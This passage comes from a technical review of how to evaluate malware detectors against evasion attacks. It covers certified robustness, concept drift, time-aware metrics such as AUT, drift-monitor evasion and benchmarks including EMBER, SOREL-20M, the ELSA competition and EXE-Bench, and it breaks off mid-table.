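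Li and colleagues found a similar failure on Windows malware. PGD had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% against models trained on MalGuise. MalGuise had ASRs of 10% to 15% against models trained on PGD, about the same as against the undefended model. The MalGuise result matters more in practice, because MalGuise produces programs that an attacker could send. PGD shifts every pixel slightly, whereas MalGuise changes a few parts of the program a lot, so training on one does little to protect against the other.

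Li and colleagues suggest running two models, one trained on each attack, and raising an alarm if either flags the file. They have not tested this, and the pair would need new thresholds to keep the combined FPR at its target.

### What a certificate guarantees

Some defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. This is certified robustness. A malicious file z has a certificate if the detector flags it and

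s(φ(z′)) ≥ t for every permitted version z′ of z

The certified detection rate is the share of all malicious files that have such a certificate. If N is the number of malicious files and C the number with a certificate for the chosen budget, the rate is C / N. Files that the detector misses without an attack count as failures, and so do files that it flags but cannot certify. For the same files, threshold and permitted changes,

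certified detection rate ≤ detection rate under the best possible attack ≤ measured detection rate under attack

Suppose the certified detection rate is 55% and the measured rate is 78%. No permitted attack can push detection below 55%, and the evaluator's attack pushed it down to 78%. For the 23% of files between the two rates, the attack failed, but there is no proof that every permitted attack would. The gap could narrow if a better attack lowered the measured rate or a better proof raised the certified rate.

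The main kinds of certificate cover very different changes.

| Basis of the certificate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A score that never falls when features rise | Any number of additions | Changes that lower a feature |
| Votes over copies with random noise | Changes to the noisy features up to a total size R | Larger changes and other features |
| Votes over copies with random deletions | Up to r insertions, deletions and substitutions | More than r edits |

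### Detectors whose score cannot fall

Malware authors can add almost unlimited useless material to a program, so a guarantee against small changes offers limited protection. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a detector withstands every permitted change if attackers can only raise its features and its score never falls when a feature rises. They call such features and models monotonic. They also prove that any detector robust in this sense is equivalent to a monotonic model on suitably transformed features.

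They chose 40 features of Windows programs that are hard to lower, such as the number of sections and of imported functions, and compared them with the much larger EMBER set. For each model, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had detected, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. "Withstood" is the share of these files that no attack got past the model.

| Model | AUC, 40 features | Withstood | AUC, EMBER features | Withstood |
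|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotonic neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |

Three entries in the first "Withstood" column are 100%, but only the two monotonic models have a guarantee. The ordinary neural network's result covers only these eight attacks. With 200 files, the 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 98.1% to 100%.

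With the EMBER features, the monotonic models have no guarantee either, because attackers can lower some of the features. For example, adding text to a file reduces the share of every byte value that the text does not contain. With these features, the monotonic models withstood slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary ones.

The guarantee reduced the AUC by 16 points for the trees and 21 for the network. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code. An attacker with the source could remove imported functions, and the proof, though still correct, would not cover that attack.

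Gimenez and colleagues also built ERDALT, a detector that learns from 1,033 altered files which combinations of features attackers cannot lower. It withstood 96% of attacks and had an AUC of 93.0%. The 96% is measured rather than certified, because ERDALT's guarantee would hold only if the training data covered every change available to the attacker.

*More Is Never Less* reduces the cost of a monotonic detector with a design called MalSets. A neural network turns each feature s of an Android app into 200 non-negative numbers hⱼ(s). The detector keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions and adds these up, using weights that cannot be negative:

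score = b + Σⱼ wⱼ × maxₛ hⱼ(s), with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Adding a feature can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so additions never lower MalSets' score. None of five attacks got a detected app past MalSets, even with up to 100 pieces of code added per app. When the weights were unrestricted, the white-box attack got 96.5% of detected apps through.

Because additions cannot undo a detection, the certified detection rate against additions equals the TPR without attack. Tests on clean data therefore show all the performance lost to the defence, while an ASR of zero doesn't show how much malware the detector catches. MalSets had an F1 of 38.4%, compared with 48.1% for the version with unrestricted weights. Another monotonic detector in the same comparison also had an ASR of zero, but its F1 was only 13.1%.

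The paper also tested detectors that keep learning from newly labelled apps while attackers disguise all their malware. The unrestricted version's F1 fell to 36.7%, or to 30.3% when attackers also tried to keep their apps from being chosen for labelling. MalSets scored 38.4% in both cases, so it led by 1.7 points in the first and 8.1 in the second. Without attacks, it trailed by 9.7 points. The break-even formula gives only a rough estimate here, because F1 does not average the way a TPR does. By that estimate, MalSets would be the better choice if attackers disguised more than about 85% of their malware in the first case, or 54% in the second.

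MalSets gives no guarantee if an attacker removes or hides the features that revealed the malware. The experiments did not include such attacks, and according to the paper, the design does not prevent poisoning.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing makes many noisy copies of an input, classifies each and takes a majority vote. If nearly all copies get the same verdict, a small change to the input cannot reverse the vote. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every feature, the certified radius is

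R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of copies that get the winning verdict. The verdict stays the same for any change whose Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes) is below R. Because p comes from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, often 99.9%.

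*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo et al., 2026) gives an example with σ = 0.3 in which 90 of 100 copies are classified as malicious, so p is about 0.78 and the radius R is about 0.23. How much protection this offers depends on the scale of the features. If one feature is the unscaled file size in bytes, adding a single byte changes it by 1, which is outside the radius.

The proof by Giri and colleagues also does not establish a guarantee for their procedure. The formula assumes Gaussian noise on every feature that the attacker may change, but they set some groups of features to zero and add noise to only a tenth of the features in the remaining groups. Their radii need another proof before anyone relies on them.

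Their measured results don't fill the gap. The researchers altered malware with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. The undefended detector caught 99.80% of the altered files, which left the defence almost no room to improve, and the smoothed detector caught 99.86%. The difference became large only when the researchers also damaged the features at random, much as they had done in training. They plot a radius for each file but do not report a certified detection rate.

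An edit-distance certificate suits files better in one respect, because it allows for changes in length. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) obtain one in *AdaptDel* by deleting random parts of a sequence many times, classifying the shortened copies and taking a vote. With high probability, the verdict then stays the same for every sequence within r insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. They tested the method on text, not malware. Even a radius of 1,000 byte edits would give no guarantee against an attacker who appends a megabyte to a program.

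### Comparing certified and measured rates

Certified and measured rates often appear side by side even though they refer to different inputs and attackers. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) reports both for detectors based on language models. Its method adds noise only to the traffic features that a remote attacker can set directly, such as packet counts and port numbers.

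On the dataset CIC-IDS-2018, one model had a measured robustness of 91.4% and a certified accuracy of 67.5%. Li points out two reasons why these figures are not directly comparable:

- The measured figure covers only inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, while the certified figure covers all inputs. The smoothed model classified about 79% of all inputs correctly, so the measured rate over all inputs is roughly 0.79 × 0.914, or 72%.
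- The attacker could change each of 14 features by up to 0.05, but the certificate covers a total Euclidean change of 0.05. To cover the attacker fully, the radius has to be 0.05 × √14, or about 0.187. At that radius, the certified accuracy is 55.0%.

After both corrections, the gap is between accuracies of about 72% and 55%. Part of it may be due to a weak attack, since the attacker planned the changes on a substitute model, and part may be due to the proof, which cannot certify every safe input. Both accuracies are measured over four classes of traffic, one of them harmless, so an operator would still need the certified detection rate for malicious traffic at a fixed FPR.

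Obtaining the certificate takes a lot of computation because the detector has to classify about 200 noisy copies of each input. Certifying one set of 120 to 168 inputs at three noise levels took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. The model also had to train on noisy data first. Without this training, its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 14.4%.

### What to report about a defence

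*DeepTrust* (2025) describes a contest for Android malware detectors in which a detector must show an FPR of at most 1% on harmless apps before the organisers measure its TPR with 0, 25, 50 and 100 changed features. A defence therefore cannot win by flagging everything, and its TPR without an attack can be compared directly with its TPR under attack.

A report on a defence needs a few more rows, because the result also depends on the choice of attack. The invented figures below assume 1,000 malicious files and one attack budget. The evaluator would repeat the attack rows for other budgets. If the evaluator tested only the attack used in training, the defence would seem worthwhile once attackers disguise 25% of their malware. Counting the worst result for each file across all the attacks raises that threshold to 46%.

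| | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| FPR on the test set (target 0.1%) | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| TPR without attack | 90% | 84% |
| TPR under the attack used in training | 60% | 78% |
| TPR under a different kind of attack | 58% | 61% |
| TPR under an adaptive attack | 55% | 64% |
| TPR, worst result per file over all attacks | 50% | 57% |
| ASR of the training attack on the 800 files that both detectors flag | 29% | 5% |
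| Certified detection rate, with the changes covered | No certificate | No certificate |
| Training time | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Time to classify one file | 10 ms | 10 ms |

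## Measuring attacks and defences as data change over time

Concept drift can make a detector much less accurate within a few years, as harmless programs start using new system functions and new malware families appear that look unlike anything in the training data. *Moirae* (2026) reports tests of Android detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. One of them, CL-Malware, was 92.5% accurate on apps from 2017 but only 61.5% accurate on apps from 2021. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android apps, shows a similar decline and finds that drift also causes trouble for methods meant to adapt detectors to new data.

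This decline can make an attack look stronger than it is. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware from the year it was trained. Two years later, an evaluator disguises new malware and the detector catches 20% of it. If the detector would have caught 40% of the new malware undisguised, drift accounts for 50 percentage points of the 70-point drop and the attack for the other 20.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

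Many evaluations hide drift by mixing files from different years and splitting them at random. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, set three conditions for a realistic test:

- Every training file must be older than every test file. Otherwise, the detector learns from malware families that it could not have met yet.
- The harmless and malicious files in each test period must date from the same time. Otherwise, the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the system functions they call.
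- The share of malware in the test set must be close to the share in real use. Too much malware inflates precision and F1.

One study tested Drebin, a linear model, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. In ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine, their F1 scores were 0.85 and 0.84. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next four years, their average F1 scores were 0.50 and 0.49. Part of this gap may come from the amount of training data, since cross-validation trains on nine-tenths of the apps from all five years, while the second test trains on apps from only one year.

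The share of malware had a similarly large effect. After training on 2014 data that was 90% malware, both detectors had an F1 of 0.39 on later apps when 10% of those apps were malicious. When 90% were malicious, the detectors scored 0.80 and 0.84. With a random split and 90% malware in both training and test data, both scored 0.98.

Breaking the second condition can lower a detector's score instead of inflating it. Drebin's F1 was 0.30 when the two classes came from different periods, and 0.47 in the comparable realistic setting. Such a score is a problem because it partly reflects the age of the apps.

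The right share of malware in the test data depends on where the detector will run. Kan and colleagues cite estimates of 6% to 16% for Android, but also a study in which most software downloads were malicious. Researchers can freely choose the share in the training data, because it is part of the detector's design.

### Area under time

To summarise performance over a long test, Kan and colleagues divide it into N equal periods and calculate a score Pₖ for each. Plotting the scores and joining them with straight lines gives N − 1 trapezoids. Each is one period wide and has an average height of (Pₖ + Pₖ₊₁)/2. The area under time (AUT) is their total area divided by their total width:

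AUT(P, N) = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ)/2] / (N − 1), where n = N

For three periods with F1 scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the AUT is

[(0.9 + 0.8)/2 + (0.8 + 0.4)/2] / 2 = (0.85 + 0.60)/2 = 0.725

The ordinary mean is 0.70. The AUT is higher because the first and last scores each belong to only one trapezoid, so they get half the weight of the middle score. Over 48 months, this makes little difference.

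Any metric can take the place of P, and AUT has the same weaknesses as the metric used. Training Drebin on 55% malware instead of 10% raised its AUT for F1 only from 0.50 to 0.51, but over the four years it reduced missed malware from 13,251 apps to 10,409 and increased false alarms from 3,201 to 12,053. The AUT of the TPR at a fixed FPR would be more useful to an operator.

An average over four years also hides when a detector does well. The table gives the AUT for F1 in each year after training.

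| Year | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All four | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Someone who retrains the detector every year needs only the first row. An AUT should therefore always come with the length of the test.

### Whether every period should count equally

Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object that AUT ignores how many samples each score is based on. Their alternative weights each period by its number of samples nₖ, where n is the total:

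T = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × F1ₖ

If the three periods above hold 1,000, 1,000 and 8,000 samples, the weighted mean is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.49

The same detector scores 0.725 by one measure and 0.49 by the other. Ponte and colleagues argue that AUT can give incorrect results because a score based on a handful of files can count as much as one based on thousands.

AUT describes performance in an average period, while the weighted mean mostly reflects the periods with the most files. If the file counts match the operator's real workload, the weighted mean is closer to what the operator will experience. Often, though, the counts only reflect how someone collected the dataset. For example, Kan and colleagues have fewer apps from late 2016 because the service that collected them gathered fewer then, which is no reason to give the detector's performance in those months less weight.

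Using longer periods is a better way to deal with unreliable scores, and Kan and colleagues already require enough samples in each period. TPR is also easier to average than F1 if every malicious file should count equally. The mean of the periods' TPRs, weighted by the number of malicious files in each, equals the TPR over all malicious files, whereas a weighted mean of F1 scores generally differs from the overall F1. If evaluators publish the score and file counts for each period, readers can calculate a weighted or unweighted average.

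Both averages depend on correct dates. Ponte and colleagues trained Windows detectors on files from 2017 or earlier and tested them on 125,921 files dated from January 2019 to April 2022. They relied on the creation date recorded in each program, which malware authors can fake, and discarded only implausible dates. VirusTotal was no better as a source of dates, because it had records for a third of the files and had first received 45% of those after the dataset's collection date.

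EMBER's decision trees and the raw-byte network MalConv both started with an F1 of 0.99, but their weighted mean F1 on the later files was 0.78 and 0.52, respectively. The best detectors' scores rose and fell between periods instead of falling steadily, which Ponte and colleagues attribute partly to false dates and periods with few files. The drop from 0.99 overstates the effect of age because the first test used a random split of the older dataset, and the later files came from a different collection.

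### Separating drift from the attack

To separate the two causes, the evaluator can take a sample of malware from every period and run the detector on both the original files and attacked copies of them. Suppose this gives the following results at a fixed FPR:

| Period | TPR, originals | TPR, attacked copies | Effect of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 20 points | 22% |
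| 2 | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 38% |
| 3 | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 50% |

If Uₖ is the TPR on the originals in period k and Aₖ the TPR on the attacked copies, the total loss since the first period is

U₁ − Aₖ = (U₁ − Uₖ) + (Uₖ − Aₖ)

The first bracket is the loss from drift, and the second is the effect of the attack. In period 3, they are 50 and 20 points. The AUT of the TPR is 0.725 for the originals and 0.475 for the attacked copies, so the attack lowers the TPR by 25 points on average.

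The ASR more than doubles between periods 1 and 3, but the effect of the attack is 20 points in both. By period 3, the old detector catches less malware even without the attack, but the malware it still catches is easier to disguise. Reporting only one of these figures would mislead readers about how the detector's age affects the attack.

The attack and its budget should stay the same in every period. The evaluator should set the threshold using harmless files from before the period under test, then measure the actual FPR in that period, because harmless files also change over time. If the operator would adjust the threshold every month, the evaluator should do the same, again using only earlier files.

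This design cannot reveal evasion techniques already in the malware. If criminals adapted their 2024 malware to evade detectors, the resulting loss counts as drift, and the attack column measures only the further loss from the evaluator's own attack. McFadden and colleagues point out that drift in malware is partly a result of such evasion.

McFadden and colleagues also measured how their attack's success rate changed as the detector aged. The ASR was 70.0% on malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% on malware from the next year, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. They attacked only malware that all seven detectors caught, so ordinary misses cannot explain the rise. It is probably because newer malware, even when detected, scores closer to the threshold. Success rates for two attacks are therefore hard to compare if one was tested on a detector trained last year and the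 other on a detector trained three years ago.

### Metrics that link robustness to time

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) proposes three measures for comparing a later year with the training year:

RobustDrop = accuracy under attack in the training year − accuracy under attack in the later year

change in ASR = ASR in the later year − ASR in the training year

amplification factor = ASR in the later year / ASR in the training year

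The study used Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven types of model. Some models used static features, which record the permissions an app requests and the events it responds to. Others used dynamic features, which count the system calls an app makes while it runs. The attacker used a substitute model to plan feature-space changes. The main attack, FGSM, takes a single step along the gradient.

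For models that were never updated, RobustDrop under FGSM tended to be larger when the gap between training and test was longer. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that they always rise together. But RobustDrop also includes the performance lost to ordinary drift. In the invented table above, the same calculation with detection rates gives 70 − 20 = 50 points for period 3, although the attack's effect in points has not changed.

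The study's own figures show how much this matters. These are for apps that ran on an emulator and models without updates:

| Features | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under FGSM | RobustDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 74.3% | 72.8% | 18.0 points |
| Static | 80.7% | 49.8% | 10.5 points |

The models with dynamic features have the larger RobustDrop even though the attack barely affected them, so nearly all of their RobustDrop must be ordinary drift. This reading is rough, because the figures summarise many combinations of models and years and don't add up exactly.

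The amplification factor removes much of this problem but is unstable when the ASR starts near zero. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% gives a factor of 3, while a rise from 20% to 40% gives only 2. For static features, where FGSM succeeded often enough for the factor to be meaningful, the median factor was about 1.0 without updates, so the attack typically succeeded no more often in later years. The ASR did increase for some models, mainly those trained on the earliest apps.

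This differs from the steep rise that McFadden and colleagues found, perhaps because their attack was much stronger and targeted only detected malware. The study's second attack, SPSA, was weaker still. With static features, all of its changes disappeared when they were converted back to valid values of 0 or 1, so its ASR of zero is not evidence of robustness.

RobustDrop can also exaggerate the benefit of retraining. For static features of apps on real devices, retraining on all earlier years cut RobustDrop from 9.6 points to 1.4, but accuracy under attack rose only from 59.6% to 61.5%. RobustDrop compares each training method with its own result in the training year, so it can fall because that result is lower.

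### Updating a hardened detector

Operators counter drift by retraining on new files, but this can undo adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues tested this over three years. Each month, they selected the 400 apps the detector was least certain about and trained it on those apps with their correct labels, a method called active learning. The table gives the AUT of F1, as a percentage, and the ASR averaged over time in the same way.

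| Detector | AUT of F1 | ASR, white-box | ASR, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Original with updates | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardened with updates | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened with robust updates | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Ordinary updates raised the hardened detector's F1 from 29.5 to 47.9, but also raised the white-box ASR from 0.1% to 19.4%. The new training apps contained no examples of the attack, so the updates did not train the detector to keep resisting it. The proposed remedy, robust active learning, attacks the malware collected in each period and adds the modified samples that evade detection to the update. This kept nearly all the gain in F1 and held the white-box ASR at 0.6%. Li and colleagues also repeated adversarial training at every monthly update.

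The low success rates depend on a fixed attacker, which learned its strategy in the training period and never adapted it to the updated detectors. In a separate test of hardened detectors without updates, the white-box version of the attack had an ASR of 9.9%, about a hundred times the 0.1% in the table. The test periods differed, but the gap suggests that the fixed attacker was weak. A stricter test would retrain the attacker after every update, with the same budget each time.

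The ASR of 0.6% also leaves out malware that the detector misses without an attack, and the detector still makes many errors, with an F1 of 49.0.

### Evading the detector and the drift monitor

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, as mentioned earlier, an attack succeeds only if a file evades both the classifier and a drift monitor that sends the k most unfamiliar files to an analyst. If u is the monitor's unfamiliarity score and uₖ the score of the k-th most unfamiliar file that month, the two conditions are

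s(φ(z′)) < t and u(z′) < uₖ

In most of the experiments, k was 500, so the analyst inspected 8% of the month's 6,212 Windows files or 12% of its 4,103 Android apps.

Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. On the Windows files, the ASR rose from 78% to 100% as the limit on changes to 17 adjustable features increased from a quarter to three-quarters of their range. But joint success could fall as the changes grew when the monitor was CADE, which measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known class. Large changes pushed malware across the classifier's threshold but also made it look unlike any known file. Transcendent, a monitor that considers the distance from a decision boundary, was easier to evade with large changes because they moved files deep into the harmless side.

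Poisoning showed a similar pattern. The strongest backdoor got all triggered malware past the classifier with only 100 poisoned files in the Windows training data. Adding more could lower joint success, because CADE's network had to tell the poisoned files apart and moved some of them away from the harmless centre.

These results do not show that CADE is safe against stronger attackers. When an attack succeeds less often with a larger budget, the attacker's search method is probably the cause. Here, the attacker planned the changes using either a substitute for the classifier or a network like CADE's, but never both together, so the attack was not adaptive.

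The test also compares each attacked file only with the month's ordinary files, so it doesn't limit how many attacked files the analyst can inspect in total. If an attacker sent 2,000 equally unfamiliar files, the analyst could inspect at most 500 of them, and the other 1,500 would get through if the classifier missed them.

Joint success, like any other success rate, needs to be compared with the rate for unaltered malware. Suppose the classifier misses 100 of 1,000 original files, and the analyst catches 60 of those. Of the attacked copies, the classifier misses 500 and the analyst catches 200 of those. The attack raises the share of files that get past the classifier by 40 percentage points, but the share that get past both rises by only 26 points, from 4% to 30%. Repeating this comparison every month, with the same k, would show whether the monitor makes up for the classifier's decline.

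## Benchmarks and rankings of detectors under attack

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare because each team picks its own files, threshold and attack. Shared datasets, benchmarks and competitions remove some of these differences.

A dataset supplies files or their features, with labels and usually a split into training and test data. Its users still choose the metric, the threshold and any attack, so two papers that use the EMBER dataset may report robustness figures that are not comparable. A benchmark fixes those choices too, so that every detector is tested in the same way. In a competition, teams build detectors for a benchmark by a deadline and the organisers rank them.

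### What the main malware datasets can test

EMBER, its successor EMBER2024 and the larger Sophos dataset appear throughout the earlier sections. *SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) describes the Sophos dataset, which contains nearly 20 million Windows files from 2017 to 2019.

| | EMBER, 2018 version | SOREL-20M | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled training files | 600,000 | 12.7 million | 2.6 million |
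| Harmless test files | 100,000 | 2.8 million | 303,000 |
| False positives expected at an FPR of 0.01% | 10 | 283 | 30 |
| Original programs included | None | 9.9 million malicious ones, disabled | None |

The first version of EMBER soon became too easy. A baseline model had an AUC above 0.999, which left little room to tell better detectors apart. SOREL-20M is large enough to compare detectors at much lower FPRs. Harang and Rudd found in their own work that three to four million validation files were enough to rank models stably. They trained each baseline model from five random seeds and advise others to check how much results vary between seeds.

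For testing attacks, access to the original programs matters more than the number of files, because researchers who have only the features can test only feature-space attacks. EMBER and EMBER2024 contain features and file fingerprints, so researchers have to download the programs from VirusTotal. When Ponte and colleagues did this for the 2017 version of EMBER, they got nearly all of the 400,000 malicious programs but only about 350,000 of the 400,000 harmless ones. Two teams that train on EMBER may therefore train on different files.

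SOREL-20M includes its malware, with two header fields set to zero so that the programs cannot run. An evaluator can alter and score these files, but has to restore the fields before checking that the altered malware still works. The dataset includes no harmless programs, because publishing them could infringe intellectual property. An evaluator can therefore use SOREL-20M to measure the TPR of a new detector that reads raw bytes, but not its FPR.

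EMBER2024 has a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated products flagged later. The set tests how well a detector handles difficult malware, though *Toward Robust Malware Detection* (Huynh, Huynh and Trinh, 2026) calls it an adversarial challenge set. It cannot show the effect of an attack, because there are no unaltered versions of the files to compare them with. The files also evaded other products, which may work quite differently from the detector under test.

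Joyce and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR. For their decision-tree model, this area was 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on the challenge set. Part of the drop comes from the mix of files, because the measure, like precision itself, depends on how common malware is. Half of the ordinary test files are malicious, but only 2% are in the challenge test, which combines the 6,315 files with the same 303,000 harmless ones. The ROC AUC, which does not depend on the mix, fell from 0.997 to 0.954. Comparing the TPR on the two sets at the same threshold would show the difference most clearly.

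Huynh and colleagues also propose a standard protocol for evaluating malware detectors. It requires time-ordered data, results at FPRs of 0.1% or less, the area under the precision-recall curve, separate results on challenge sets, and a checklist for deployment. These requirements are sensible, but none of them involves attacking the detector, for example with files altered to evade it.

For Android, *LAMDA* (2025) and *McNdroid* provide apps from many years for measuring concept drift.

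### The ELSA Android competition

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, maintains a benchmark for Android malware detectors. The contest mentioned earlier, held at the SaTML 2025 conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used this benchmark as its basis. In *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues describe the contest's three tracks, which teams could enter separately.

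| Track | Test | Condition | Ranking metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature-space attack with up to 25, 50 or 100 changed features | FPR of at most 1% | TPR at 100 changes |
| 2 | Attack on the app files, with up to 100 changed features | FPR of at most 1% | TPR under attack |
| 3 | Newer apps, no attack | None | AUT of F1 |

All teams trained on the same 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. The test apps date from January 2020 to June 2022. Tracks 1 and 2 use 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps, and Track 3 uses four test sets of 25,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. The periods of the four sets overlap, so scores on neighbouring sets partly reflect the same months. ELSA labels an app malicious if at least ten antivirus products flag it and harmless if none does. It leaves out apps flagged by one to nine products, which probably makes the test easier than real use.

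The teams ran the attack code on their own detectors and submitted the scores. To make cheating harder, the organisers ask teams to publish their code and models, and may repeat any test.

The FPR condition is only an upper limit, so the detectors in Tracks 1 and 2 do not all run at the same FPR.

### How the order changes with the metric

*DeepTrust* describes the winner of Track 1, a system of the same name, and gives results for its competitors. The organisers' two baselines, DREBIN and SecSVM, are linear classifiers. SecSVM spreads its weights more evenly than DREBIN, so a few changes have less effect. SVM-CB limits the weights of features that are unstable over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained in stages to keep the correct predictions of its earlier versions.

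| Detector | FPR | TPR, no attack | TPR, 25 feature changes | TPR, 100 feature changes | TPR, altered apps | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.7819 |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.7705 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.7597 |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.6155 |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.7927 |

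DREBIN has the best AUT but ranks last under both attacks. When 100 features were changed, it detected none of the 1,250 malicious apps. C-PCT has the worst AUT but did best among the official entrants in Track 2. DeepTrust, which was not an official entrant in that track, detected far more of the altered apps than C-PCT. SVM-CB, which was designed to cope with drift, has a lower AUT than DREBIN.

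In Track 1, DeepTrust detected 249 of 1,250 apps and SecSVM detected 68. The paper describes this as a relative improvement of 266%, but DeepTrust still missed four out of five apps. For Track 2, the paper gives DeepTrust's advantage over C-PCT as 217% in one place and 117% in another. The correct figure is 117%, because DeepTrust detected 2.17 times as many apps.

DeepTrust also raised more false alarms, flagging 49 of the 5,000 harmless apps while DREBIN flagged 18. If DREBIN's threshold were lowered until it also flagged 49, it would probably catch more unaltered malware, so DeepTrust's one-point lead without an attack means little. The 95% Wilson interval for DeepTrust's FPR runs from 0.7% to 1.3%, so its true FPR may be above the limit.

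The FPR limit affects the ranking. SAdvNet, one of the two neural networks inside DeepTrust, would not have qualified on its own because its FPR was 1.7%. Without the limit, it would have ranked above DeepTrust at 25 changes, with a TPR of 47.0% compared with 43.3%, but below it at 100 changes, with 12.4% compared with 19.9%.

### Whether a fixed attack suits a new defence

A fixed attack subjects all entrants to the same test, which later researchers can repeat. But a detector can do well against it for reasons that would not help against other attacks.

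Both attacks in the competition use a genetic algorithm. It makes many altered versions of an app, keeps those with the lowest malware scores, combines and changes them, and repeats. It uses only the detector's output score. ELSA describes the Track 1 attacker as knowing the model, but the attack code does not use that knowledge.

DeepTrust's design makes its output score a poor guide for such a search. If SAdvNet scores an app at 0.78 or higher, the system outputs that score. Otherwise, a second network, wAdvNet, usually takes over, and the system outputs SAdvNet's score only if wAdvNet finds nothing suspicious and a further check is inconclusive. The system raises an alarm when the output score reaches 0.5.

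Suppose SAdvNet gives an app a score of 0.80 and wAdvNet gives it 0.95. The attack finds a change that lowers SAdvNet's score to 0.77 and leaves wAdvNet's at 0.95. The app is now closer to evading the system, but the system's output has risen from 0.80 to 0.95 because it now comes from wAdvNet. An algorithm that selects for low scores would tend to discard this change.

An adaptive attacker with access to both networks could try to avoid the problem by lowering their scores together, since the published rules always let an app through if both scores are below 0.5. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked both parts of PAD-SMA in this way, its apparent robustness almost disappeared.

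The same might not happen to DeepTrust. An attacker has to fool two different networks, which is a real obstacle and may explain some of the improvement over SAdvNet alone. But the misleading score could produce the same improvement, and the results of the competition's attack are consistent with both explanations. The same doubt applies to the Track 2 result. The attack cut the number of apps that DREBIN detected from 966 to 47, so it clearly works, but it cut the number that DeepTrust detected only from 979 to 971.

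DeepTrust's developers also tuned it for the attack budgets used in the competition. They chose adversarial training settings that maximised the geometric mean of the TPR at 0, 25, 50 and 100 changes on validation apps, with a penalty for false alarms. The rules allowed this, but part of DeepTrust's lead over the baselines may reflect the tuning.

A competition could reduce this advantage by keeping a second attack secret until the deadline, or by adding a round in which other teams attack the submitted detectors. Outsiders can still run such a round for the 2025 entries, because entrants have to publish their models.

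### EXE-Bench and its four scores

EXE-Bench, the benchmark by Ponte and colleagues whose temporal score appeared in the previous section, ranks 30 Windows detectors. They are the EMBER decision trees, five neural networks that read programs directly or as images, and 24 certified versions of four of those networks. The team trained all 30 on the same files and computed four scores for each:

P = F1 on the test set

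T = mean F1 over later periods, weighted by the number of files in each

R = (1/B) × area under the detection rate from budget 0 to budget B

I = e^(−t)

Here B is the largest edit distance in any of the attacks, and t is the average time in seconds to classify a file without a graphics card. The overall score is the plain average:

S = (P + T + R + I) / 4

For P and T, the threshold allows an FPR of 1%, except for the certified models, which decide by majority vote and so have no fixed FPR. The attacks modify real files, starting from 5,000 malicious test programs and using up to 500 queries per program. One replaces the old DOS header that Windows programs still carry, one inserts up to 4,096 bytes before the first section, and several versions of GAMMA add sections from harmless programs.

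The table shows five of the 30 models. BBDnn is a neural network that reads only the first 100 kilobytes of a program. Its FDRS version splits the program into chunks, classifies each chunk and takes a vote, and its RsDel version does the same with copies of the program that have random parts deleted.

| Model | P | T | R | I | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
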